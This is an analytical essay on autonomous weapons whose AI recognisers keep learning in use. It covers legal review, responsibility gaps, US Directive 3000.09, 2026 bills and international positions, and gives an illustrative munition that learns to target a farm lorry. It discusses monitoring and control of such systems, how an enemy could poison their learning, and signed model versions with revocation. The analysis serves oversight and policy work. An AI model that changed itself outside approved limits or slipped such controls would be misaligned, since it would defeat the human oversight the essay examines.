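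This would suit the team that retrains the munition to recognise vehicles covered with tyres. They know they have changed it, and they can describe the change and send a lawyer the test results. When a munition retrains itself, nothing prompts anyone to ask for a review. Local lawyers may also lack the expertise. Buchan accepts that battlefield commanders and their advisers can carry out reviews, but warns that they may not have the technical knowledge to assess an AI system, or access to people who do.

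Wood and Hamilton would start legal review earlier and run it alongside development, by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. The advisers would comment at the company's discretion. If review begins only when a system is ready to deploy, it can find a defect that engineers have already built into several later versions, all of which then need expensive rework. Advisers could also question the learning rule itself, for example by objecting to the use of a radar signal as proof of what the camera image shows.

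Wood and Hamilton's proposal leaves two gaps for a weapon that learns in use. A company could decline to consult its advisers about the riskiest part of its design, and no adviser is present when the weapon learns something in flight. They present the proposal as a way to support and speed up existing reviews, which makes it a better fit for retrained models than for weapons that learn in use.

### Review that continues during use

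Vestner and Rossi describe a growing consensus for "runtime verification". Regulators would certify a learning system for a limited set of scenarios, while acknowledging that unexpected ones remain. Developers would then monitor the system throughout its use and report to the regulators, who could re-evaluate it and require corrections. The aim is to prevent unpredictable learning from leading to violations of the law and to keep the people responsible in control.

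The second promise is plausible where communications work. The first depends on recognising a violation before it happens. Fixed rules can detect that a weapon is about to leave its permitted area, but not that its target is a farmer's lorry. Footage of the strike could help prevent later mistakes, but it would come too late for the lorry's driver.

Kwik accepts that some first failures are unavoidable and focuses on preventing them from recurring. He imagines autonomous drones that mistake civilians for targets because of a traditional clothing pattern seen from one angle. Testers had checked typical local clothing, but not from that angle. Over a month, several platoons report similar deaths, but each commander treats them as isolated accidents and the drones stay in use.

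The drones have not changed since reviewers approved them, and people have only now discovered a fault that was already there. A rule requiring a new review after a modification would therefore not apply, and freezing the model wouldn't solve the problem either. Kwik wants reviewers to treat every approval as provisional, collect evidence from use without waiting for complaints, and revise their conclusions quickly. In this case they might ban the drones from regions where people wear such clothing. Because a formal review could take longer than the month in which the deaths occurred, he also wants units to share reports with one another and with their superiors.

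Kwik says the law doesn't yet require armies to keep reviewing a weapon after they adopt it. Article 36 refers to study, development, acquisition and adoption, and he finds it hard to read a later duty into it. Armies would also need better information for such reviews. He cites research showing that American assessments after strikes often rest on incomplete data, and that most focus on whether the attack achieved its military purpose, with little attention to civilians.

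Kwik thinks online learning may be invaluable against adaptive enemies, though it makes a system harder to predict. Online learning would also weaken his own remedy, because a report from one platoon helps the others only if their drones share the fault, and drones that learn separately may not. The fault may also have disappeared by the time an investigator looks for it.

### Withdrawing permission after an unauthorised update

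In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that states register each autonomous system together with the model version that reviewers approved. The record would show whether the model was fixed or could change, and checks during use would compare the system with its record. An unauthorised learning update would be grounds for revoking the system's permission to operate. On a physical weapon, dedicated hardware would enforce the revocation. If the weapon had lost contact, its permission would expire at the area and time limits set before launch.

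The comparison could be simple. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the munition's weights file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change the code. This check would detect Tuesday's first training step, long before the lorry's score approached 0.90. Its main advantage over the legal tests is that nobody has to decide whether the change is material.

The hash also can't show whether an update is harmful or useful. If the army authorises learning in general, the hash will keep changing and show only that learning has taken place. The check works well if the army authorises only particular tested versions, but it is then enforcing a freeze. The record would also have to include any stored table of sightings, because that can change the munition's behaviour too.

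Blycha and colleagues leave applying their system to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper, and they list testing it in practice among their open questions. Their proposal is most useful for making a review enforceable, because a lawyer who approves one version of a weapon usually cannot tell whether it is still the version in use.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

A lawful review doesn't settle who is to blame if the munition later kills a lorry driver. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a learning machine causes harm, it can happen that nobody may justly be held responsible. His argument can be set out in four steps:

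1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know enough to predict its behaviour, and they must be able to act differently in the light of what they know.
2. Somebody has that control over an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and the operator uses it within the specification. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer answers for the result. If the operator ignores the instructions, the operator does.
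3. A machine that learns in use acts on rules that it has formed from its own experience. The manufacturer didn't write those rules, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict them.
4. Neither of them therefore has the control that responsibility requires, and it would be unjust to blame either.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so he concluded that it would have to face the gap.

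The third step describes the munition fairly well. Nobody wrote a rule to attack lorries loaded with tyres, and no engineer could have calculated on Sunday how the recogniser would score them on Friday. The first step is more doubtful, because it makes responsibility depend on predicting the particular act, and people are often held responsible for risks whose exact outcome they couldn't foresee.

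Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he argued that nobody can be when an autonomous weapon causes them. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices are theirs. The commander's order didn't determine whom the weapon would attack. The machine can't be responsible either, because nothing could count as punishing it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are not fully responsible themselves.

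Sparrow had in mind machines with far more independence than this munition, which only compares pictures with a threshold. The commander chooses where and when the munition flies, for how long, and whether it may learn. Those choices largely determine how many lorries it encounters and how much its weights can change, so the commander has more control than Sparrow's argument implies.

Heather Roff and David Danks (2018), in "Trust but Verify", ask what would justify soldiers in relying on an autonomous weapon. They distinguish two kinds of trust. The first depends on a record of predictable behaviour and suits any tool. The second depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions, and it lets a soldier trust a comrade in a situation neither has faced before. Roff and Danks think a truly autonomous weapon will be too unpredictable in war for the first kind, and that the way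 armies buy and train with weapons prevents soldiers from developing the second.

Soldiers can have the first kind of trust in a frozen munition within the conditions in which engineers tested it, but a learning munition keeps changing after the tests that justified that trust. The second kind seems impossible with either, since a recogniser that scores pictures has no values for a soldier to understand. This counts against Matthias on the question of blame. If commanders have no good grounds for trusting a weapon, its unpredictability is a reason not to launch it, and they can't easily use that unpredictability as an excuse afterwards.

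### The person who fields the weapon

The usual reply to Matthias is that the blame lies with an earlier decision. An owner who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park can't predict which child it will bite, but is still responsible for letting it loose. Similarly, an officer who fields a weapon knowing it may learn to attack the wrong objects is responsible for taking that risk.

Blycha and colleagues find support for this in civil liability law. Courts ask whether a person could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not exactly how it happened. An AI system's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk, so the person who deployed it can't use that unpredictability to deny liability. For the munition, it was enough to know that a recogniser which trains itself on radar signals might learn to attack something harmless that happened to be near a radar, without foreseeing a score of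 0.92 for one lorry.

An enemy who switches on a radar beside farm lorries to mislead the munition shares the blame. That doesn't clear the officer, because such tricks are predictable.

Blycha and colleagues answer Matthias's main claim, but they don't close every gap in responsibility. They rely on civil cases, mostly about companies and public bodies, where the usual result is compensation. Criminal guilt is harder to establish. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so an officer who carelessly fields a learning weapon may deserve dismissal without having committed a war crime. The state is still responsible for the conduct of its own forces, but a payment by the state doesn't hold any individual to account.

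Several people can count as having fielded the weapon. A minister bought it, engineers chose its learning rule, a lawyer approved it and a commander launched it. Each could say that someone else made the decisive choice. An army can reduce this problem by naming one officer before launch to accept the risk of the weapon's learning, and by recording what that officer knew.

Some deaths may be nobody's fault. Kwik recognises "genuine accidents", in which people take every feasible precaution and a failure still occurs. His drone example is meant to be one, at least the first time the failure happens. A frozen munition could also cause such an accident, since one that only just meets its standard makes about one wrongful engagement in 500 flights. The people who set that standard are answerable for accepting it, but if it was reasonable, no one may be to blame for the particular death. Ordinary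 artillery already raises the same problem.

### Whether online learning changes the problem in kind

Online learning makes responsibility harder to establish, but it doesn't seem to create a new kind of moral problem. A frozen neural network is also too complex for anyone to predict its output for every image, and Kwik's drones kill civilians without learning anything after deployment. If being unable to predict each act removed responsibility, it would do so for frozen weapons too. With either kind of weapon, people decide to accept a risk, and others can judge whether their reasons were good enough.

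A frozen munition's faults exist before launch, so more testing could in principle have found them, and investigators can ask whether the army tested enough. If a commander approves a learning munition's flight on Sunday and it learns a fault on Thursday, no test of Sunday's weights could have revealed that fault. Matthias is right about that, but investigators can instead examine the decision to allow learning and the limits placed on it. A commander who launches a munition with unlimited learning knows that there is no measured error rate for the version that will choose the target, as there would be for a frozen munition.

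The difference between frozen and learning munitions grows after the first accident. Once a frozen munition has attacked a lorry loaded with tyres, every commander with the same version can know about the fault, and the next such death is hard to call an accident. If munitions learn separately, each mistake may be new, and commanders could plead ignorance each time unless the army treats the first few mistakes as evidence against allowing the learning at all.

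Investigators also need evidence of why the munition dived at the lorry, but the impact destroys its computer. If its weights were frozen, engineers can test an identical copy at the base by showing it the same kind of picture. If the munition had changed its weights since take-off, the only copy of the version that made the decision may have been destroyed in the impact.

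## What governments have ruled on changes after fielding

No treaty in force deals specifically with weapons that keep learning in use, so most of the relevant rules are national. The most detailed public ones appear to be in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive does not permit or ban online learning by name. Whether it allows such learning depends on how its testing and approval rules apply when a weapon changes itself.

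The loitering munition would fall under the strictest of those rules. An operator can assign a semi-autonomous weapon a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of target. The munition attacks any air-defence vehicle it finds, so it selects its own targets and is an autonomous weapon.

### Tests after each change

American forces give a new weapon an initial operational test in realistic conditions. After that, "any further changes to the system" require appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. The rule would cover a new entry in the munition's table of sightings as well as a change to its weights. Testers must use simulation and other automated tools wherever feasible. They must also identify any new operating state, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing instructs them to test how the weapon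 behaves in it.

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Engineers would normally count modes such as searching, tracking and diving. On that reading, the munition that learned about tyres between Tuesday and Friday still searches, tracks and dives, so it has no new operating state and the farm lorry problem goes untested. But a model's weights are also a vector that reflects the status of the system. If they count, a few hundred training steps in one flight create a few hundred new states, each needing its own tests, which makes online learning impossible in practice.

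Another rule might apply to the lorry example. Operational tests on the whole weapon may have to be repeated if a change alters its state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move from one state to another. The munition goes from searching to diving when a score reaches 0.90, and learning changes which objects reach that score, so learning arguably changes the matrix. An official could reply that the matrix has not changed because the threshold is still 0.90.

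The directive also leaves "critical safety features" undefined. If the term covers only things like the abort command and the boundary of the permitted area, a recogniser could get much worse at distinguishing lorries from air-defence vehicles and still pass. A separate duty partly closes this gap. The armed services must watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing, to stay confident that it will avoid unintended engagements. Even a frozen munition may therefore need new tests when its surroundings change, for example when farmers start hanging nets on their tractors.

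### Who does the reprogramming

The directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, senior officials must verify that the armed forces can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive's requirement for rapid reprogramming fits retrain and release better than online learning, because somebody has to notice the unintended behaviour and prepare a correction, and the corrected version is itself a change that needs testing. The requirements for speed and testing conflict only because testing takes time. Checking a new version against the munition's standard takes about a month of trials, which few people would call rapid. The directive gives no figure for how fast reprogramming must be or how much testing is enough after a small change.

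Engineers can test the whole range of an autopilot's gain before fielding, but they can't do the same for the recogniser's weights. A supporter of online learning could argue that the learning process was tested as part of the system, so new weights no more change the system than a new gain value does, but this reasoning works only for the gain. Commanders must also use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing, which is hard to do when launching the munition on Friday if the tests covered the recogniser as it was on Sunday and it has kept learning since.

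The directive therefore seems to leave room for adaptation within limits that engineers have already tested, and for a second model that learns in the background and is used only once approved. It leaves very little room for a recogniser that uses what it has learned within the same flight. But this conclusion takes several steps of interpretation, and the word "appropriate" gives a determined official some freedom to decide that a brief automatic check on board is enough testing.

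### Senior approval and the urgent-need waiver

Most autonomous weapons that attack need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from a slightly different group of three before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approvals no longer cover it.

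This test is better than the legal ones in one respect. It compares a munition with the version officials approved, so one that changes a little at a time can't avoid review. The result still depends heavily on how broadly officials worded the approval. If it covered "camouflaged air-defence vehicles", a version retrained on tyres probably falls within it, but if it covered only the disguises known that spring, tyres are a new countermeasure. Officials could also approve a retraining process rather than each version, as Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, has proposed.

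Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that engage equipment, not people, to defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks. The gun that learned to ignore drones from a certain valley could be one of these. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt, which probably covers many jammers. The testing rules still apply to all these weapons.

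In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver covers the section on reviews and the paragraph that requires them, but not the section on testing. An emergency therefore doesn't formally allow anyone to field an untested weapon or let a weapon change itself without tests. But the waiver removes the step at which senior officials would have to verify that the tests took place.

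Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of granting one of these waivers, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. To illustrate again, fifty munitions that each flew once a day, with 20 encounters per flight, would have 30,000 encounters in those 30 days. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon need not send a further notice if it extends a waiver, and they want Congress to require one.

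### The revision that has not appeared

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign of a new version, so the public can't yet tell what it will require on learning or retesting. The 2023 text appears to remain in force.

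The department may have revised the directive without publishing the new version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice isn't a public release.

The memorandum contains no specific instruction about weapons that learn, but two of its general requirements would be hard for such a weapon to meet. The first is controllability, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. A munition that learns while out of contact fails this requirement because its operators can neither monitor nor correct it until it returns.

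The second requires that no company or adversary be able to "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Coming after the dispute with Anthropic, this requirement probably targets suppliers mainly. Taken literally, though, it also rules out any weapon that an enemy could retrain by staging scenes for it. An enemy who parks a radar beside farm lorries, and so teaches a munition to attack the lorries, has materially modified it without the government's knowledge.

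Some critics worry more about the pace of the revision. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid update, and asked how the department would limit them if the new version sped up fielding or compressed testing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends defining more tightly what counts as a specific target group and adding language on AI agents that help to plan attacks. Both changes would address real gaps, but neither would settle whether a weapon's own training counts as a change to the system, which one sentence in the revised directive could do.

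### What Congress might add

Several bills introduced in June 2026 would turn parts of the directive into law, so a defence secretary couldn't rewrite them alone. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* copies the rules on testing after fielding almost word for word. It would require a new review when a modified weapon differs "materially" from the approved one, rather than "substantially", as in the directive.

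Schiff's bill also comes closest to a rule on weapons that change themselves. It would require designers to build in limits on a weapon's authorised actions, targets and area, and would bar the weapon from expanding or modifying those limits without explicit human authorisation. This would clearly stop a munition from adding bridges to its list of targets. It is less clear that it would stop the recogniser from learning to classify a lorry as an air-defence vehicle, because the list would still contain only air-defence vehicles. The same ambiguity makes it hard to distinguish an improvement in aim from a change of target.

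Another clause of Schiff's bill would have a larger effect. It would bar an unmanned weapon that had lost communications from selecting and engaging targets an operator had not already chosen. Onboard learning is most useful when a weapon is cut off, so the clause would remove much of the reason for it. The same limit would apply to a munition with a frozen model whenever the enemy jammed its link, so commanders would probably resist the clause.

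Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would let the Pentagon field a weapon that engages targets without human supervision only after the director of operational testing certifies it. The director would have to confirm reliable operation, "including retesting following any significant software update or change in operational environment". An independent team would also have to try to deceive the weapon, for example by jamming or spoofing it. The retesting clause is welcome but awkwardly drafted. Certification comes before fielding, so it isn't obvious how the clause would apply to an update a year later. A lawyer could also argue that "software update" covers only changes people install, not the weapon's own training.

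The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. Liang reports that the draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial portions of Kelly's. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, set up a store of reports on failures and near misses, and require weapons to keep records of their target selection data and logic. The record-keeping rule would be hard to meet for a munition that learns in flight and destroys itself on impact. To preserve the logic behind a strike, the munition would have to transmit its changed weights, or everything needed to reconstruct them, before it dived.

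The manual override requirement in the Coons–Reed bill is poorly suited to weapons that keep learning. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes a requirement for a manual override until AI systems reach "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems". A frozen weapon that passes keeps its measured reliability while conditions stay similar, but one that keeps learning might pass in March and be much less reliable by May, after its owners had removed the override. The rule would need to tie the exemption to a particular version.

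The House committee's draft is less detailed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures that identify the human commanders responsible for each use of force. It would also extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A vote to move towards debate on the Senate bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

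### A smaller testing office

The directive and the main bills all rely on the office of the director of operational testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. It also faces the proposed two-thirds cut in its funding. A rule that the office must direct the testing of every significant change is less effective if the office has too few staff to review the results.

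The number of changes is likely to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters that would start operating by October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap unmanned systems quickly and working "to operationalize adaptation". If that means releasing tested versions every few days, it could answer the best argument for online learning without any weapon changing itself. But each version would need testing, and an army that can write updates faster than it can test them might start to find self-training weapons attractive, because it would not have to wait for a test report before each change.

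### The Political Declaration and British policy

The United States has also promoted a looser international standard, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It isn't legally binding, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Unlike the directive, it addresses learning directly. Under the declaration, states should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded in "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI.

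The declaration's wording on safety features closely matches the directive's, but its remedy is weaker. The directive requires testing after a change, whereas the declaration accepts monitoring, which may detect a fault only after the weapon has acted on it. That may be enough for a system that sorts maintenance records. Monitoring the munition could mean watching the lorry's score rise from flight to flight, which would be possible only if the monitored pictures included a lorry. The declaration also implicitly permits states to field self-learning systems, with no exception for weapons.

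The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires AI-enabled systems to perform within acceptable limits. The ministry must regularly review those limits and test systems against them, particularly as the systems learn and evolve or move to new settings. A later internal directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, turned the ministry's principles into instructions for the teams that build and buy such systems.

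Regular testing helps only if the interval between tests is shorter than the time a weapon takes to learn something dangerous. Under the learning limit imagined for the legal reviewers, two flights were enough to raise an object's score from 0.45 to the dive threshold. A monthly test would come far too late, and testing after every flight would come close to retrain and release. Britain also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement could be setting limits before launch, so the phrase doesn't exclude learning within them.

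### China's test of "evolution"

Of the major powers, China singles out learning most clearly in its stated position. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" systems, which it described by five characteristics: lethality, the absence of human control throughout a task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate killing, and evolution. By evolution, China means that the device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

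That would prohibit very little, although it sounds like a ban on online learning. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, so one that evolves but has an off switch would be acceptable. Hardly any army would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that killed without regard to its target. As Simmons-Edler and colleagues objected, requiring a weapon to evolve also leaves out most current systems.

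The test of human expectations also works badly for the munition. Its engineers wanted it to learn to recognise vehicles covered with tyres, so that lesson was expected. What it learned about the farm lorry was unexpected, but this gave it no new function and only made it less accurate at its old job. A weapon can therefore become dangerous through learning without evolving in China's sense.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

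In 2021, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It also proposed banning those that target people. It would allow the rest only where civilians are not present, with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use.

This rule suits learning weapons better than China's because it applies whether the unpredictable behaviour is a new function or an old one done badly. It allows the autopilot's adaptive gain but would probably exclude a munition whose recogniser changes without limit, since on Friday the commander couldn't explain which objects it would attack. The word "sufficiently" is a problem because nobody can predict how even a frozen recogniser will classify every picture. The rule needs something like a tested error rate before anyone can apply it,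 and a frozen munition can have one. Even with a tested error rate, the ICRC's restriction on places with civilians would keep the munition out of farmland, where its worst mistakes would happen.

### The November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed these ideas for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The United Nations had called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the mandate.

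The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

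Jurist's account of the outcome does not mention weapons that learn, and the experts have not finished their text, so any wording on the subject could still change. Governments did adopt the experts' 2023 report by consensus. It calls for limits, where necessary, on types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Such limits would cap the number of lorries a learning munition meets but would not control what it learns about them. A stricter rule on learning would need the consent of China, which has proposed a narrow one, and of the United States, whose own directive is still awaiting revision.

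## Freezing the model in use and updating it between missions

Armed forces can most easily meet a demand for tests after every change if they keep a weapon's model frozen in use and change it only between missions. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. An army should not let a weapon choose what to attack without evidence, gathered beforehand, that it rarely strikes the wrong target.
2. Such evidence belongs to the version that testers examined.
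3. A weapon that learns in use acts on versions that nobody has examined.
4. Whatever a weapon learns should therefore wait for testing before it can affect a strike.

This argument concerns what an army knows about a weapon at launch, so someone can accept it without believing that frozen models perform well.

### An objection to each step

Armies often use force without the evidence that the first step requires. They don't put new gunners through 30,000 trials, or retest them as they keep learning in combat. An untested weapon may also be the least bad choice. A commander who would otherwise shell a wood with unguided artillery might kill fewer farmers by sending a loitering munition that nobody has fully tested. That may be true, but it is a claim about failure rates, so the commander still needs some evidence, however rough. The comparison with gunners is a weaker argument, because armies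 have long experience of how people change in combat, an officer can ask a gunner why he fired, and one gunner's bad lesson doesn't spread to fifty others overnight.

Test results depend on the conditions as well as the model version, so they go out of date even if the weights stay the same. A frozen version should therefore have an expiry date. But freezing makes outdated results easier to update, because testers can run the same version on last week's recordings, and whatever they find applies to every copy in the fleet.

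A supporter of online learning could answer the third step by proposing that the weapon keep training a background copy of its recogniser and switch to it only after the copy passes a test on board. The weapon would seldom have the ground truth needed to score such a test, but the argument for freezing doesn't rule the proposal out, because the weights that control the dive stay fixed between switches. The third step therefore applies only to learning that takes effect immediately, which is the kind that might defeat a new disguise within a single flight.

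Even if the first three steps are true, waiting for a tested replacement can kill people, because the old version may have become so bad at telling tractors from air-defence vehicles that an untested one would probably do better. Until the new version is ready, though, the army can ground the munition or send it only to places where the old results still hold. The army will miss some targets, and those targets may go on to kill some of its soldiers, but the munition puts no more farmers at risk. However, the army can't ground or move a gun that is defending a base in the middle of an attack.

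The argument also allows harmless tuning, such as the autopilot adjusting its gain. The munition can learn which pictures are most worth recording, because a bad choice only wastes storage. It could learn a new search route only with a cap on encounters.

An unforeseen attack is the hardest case for freezing the model. Suppose a warship that has lost contact is attacked by drones that its frozen recogniser classifies as birds. Its software could retrain on the first wave and might recognise the second. There may be few bystanders at sea, and the crew could die if the ship does nothing. The crew should first try a fallback that engineers have already tested, such as a fixed rule to fire at anything approaching above a set speed. If that fails, an officer could reasonably switch on learning for that attack alone. Afterwards the crew could discard the new weights and keep the recordings for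 engineers. This exception doesn't help the case for a learning munition, because it can fly home instead.

### From a recording to a new version

Retrain and release starts with each munition recording its pictures, the model's scores for them and the model's version number on every flight. A munition that dives destroys its recorder, so engineers rely on transmitted pictures and on the munitions that return. DefenseScoop (2026) describes a US Navy kit called DECK that similarly collects thousands of hours of sensor data about a ship's surroundings and turns it into data for updating other systems on board.

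Analysts then label the pictures. They should examine a random sample as well as the frames with uncertain scores, because a well-disguised vehicle can get a very low score. Before training begins, someone splits the labelled data by place and date and sets part of it aside for testing. If pictures of the same lorry end up in both the training and test data, the new version can pass the test by memorising that lorry.

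Engineers retrain the model on a mixture of new and old pictures so that it can still recognise vehicles in conditions covered by the old pictures, such as snow. They record the data and settings so that they can rebuild the same version if needed. Then they run the old and new versions on the same cases and look for regressions. They should set the pass mark before testing, since a team that has spent a week on a new version will be tempted to explain away a few newly misidentified lorries.

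A named officer approves or rejects the result after seeing which cases got worse, and can also set conditions, such as use in daylight only. If the officer approves, their computer calculates a hash of the whole package, including the weights, the dive threshold and any stored table of sightings, and signs the hash digitally with a secret key. Each munition carries the matching public key and uses it to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this package. If the check fails, the munition keeps its old version. The munition also needs a way to reject versions that the army has withdrawn, because their signatures remain valid. The check doesn't test the quality of the model, so a dangerous version will load normally if an officer has signed it.

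The new version should go to only a few units at first. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that three of the fifty munitions get it, and for five days an operator has to confirm each dive. At 20 encounters a day each, the three munitions will have 300 encounters in total. If the new version chooses the wrong target once in 100 encounters, there is a 95% chance that it will propose at least one wrongful dive, which the operator can refuse. These flights need a working radio link and an operator who can recognise the mistake. They reveal very little about errors as rare as one in 10,000, so they can't replace the earlier tests.

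Once the whole fleet has the new version, engineers watch for signs of trouble, such as a jump from 75 to 200 dives per 10,000 encounters. If they find a fault, they reinstall the previous version, or ground the fleet if that one is also unsafe. A munition that has lost contact can't receive either order, so its approval should expire after a set time, much like the expiring permissions that Blycha and colleagues propose.

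### How fast American programmes update

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. In a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain, Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major who led the project, said that recognising objects on sand is different from recognising them on rock or among debris. He said the Navy had needed six months to deploy a new model and now needed less than a week. The Navy sends the model remotely when a drone surfaces, so nobody has to take the drone out of the water.

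Other figures come from Domino Data Lab, which supplies software for the project. Domino claims to have helped cut retraining from 12 months to six days, and deployment to the drones from six months to six days. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, reports that in April the Navy awarded the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its role, while Iranian mines threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. As a hypothetical example, Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

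Ksiazek's account supports the company's claim about speed, though he was describing his own project. None of these accounts includes the models' error rates before and after an update, or the share of the week spent on testing. Mistakes also have different consequences here because sailors review the images that the drones send. A false alarm mainly wastes time, although a missed mine could sink a ship. AMMO weakens one argument for training on board, because an underwater vehicle that surfaces regularly can receive a finished model instead. Underwater vehicles that spend weeks away from their operators had seemed to need onboard training most.

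Lockheed Martin makes similar claims for the Aegis naval combat system. Improving Aegis used to require a full software update, which could take months because of certification and testing. According to the company, engineers can now update the system on the same certified baseline, with automated tests, in days or even hours. Keeping the surrounding software fixed is a sensible way to save time, but the model's weights help determine which radar tracks the system treats as threats. Certifying the baseline therefore doesn't establish that new weights are safe, and the company gives no details of what its automated tests cover. If the company's plan to bring learning close to real time left no time for testing and approval, Aegis would move from retrain and release to online learning.

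Jim Rebesco, chief executive of the Texas software company Striveworks, claimed an even shorter cycle after a demonstration for the Navy. He said the company usually aimed to have an updated model fully tested within 24 hours, so that "you know exactly what the performance is" (Burgess, *Striveworks Demonstrates Ability to Update AI Continuously at Sea*). No test can measure performance exactly. Even if testers could run 1,000 realistic trials in that day and found no errors, they could rule out only an error rate above about three in 1,000.

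Developers made rapid changes to the software that flies the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. In early December 2022, developers working for DARPA loaded AI software onto the aircraft and flew it several times over several days, according to DARPA (2023). Less than a year later, the AI was flying practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but never had to during the dogfights.

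A skilled team can evidently change such software quickly without losing control of the aircraft. The flights are much weaker evidence that the software was reliable. Even if one unchanged version had completed all 21 flights without a fault, testers could have ruled out only failure rates above about 13% per flight, and the software in fact kept changing. Rapid change was acceptable because safety pilots could take over, but a munition has nobody on board to do so.

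### Approving the process instead of each model

Senior Pentagon officials can't hold a full review of a weapon every week. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen asked whether every retrained model would have to go through the senior review again. He noted that the review was already so demanding that no part of the department had tried to pass it. Repeating it after each round of training could make it impossible to pass.

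Allen proposed that senior officials approve the process that produces new models. They would judge how developers obtain new training data and how testers decide whether an update is robust and reliable. They would also state which new features require another full review. Allen compared this to how regulators handle software updates in cars.

Officials might approve retraining the munition to recognise new disguises on vehicle types already on the target list, and require each version to pass a hidden test on 2,000 lorries. Engineers would need another senior review before they added a type of target, lowered the dive threshold or sent the munition to a more crowded region. Officials could then concentrate on changes to the weapon's purpose or its risk to civilians, and leave routine updates to the testers.

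A sound update process can still produce a bad model, so approving the process is only as safe as its final test. Officials would have to renew that test regularly and specify that people run it before release. Without the requirement that people run it, a supplier could argue that the munition may carry out the approved process by itself in flight.

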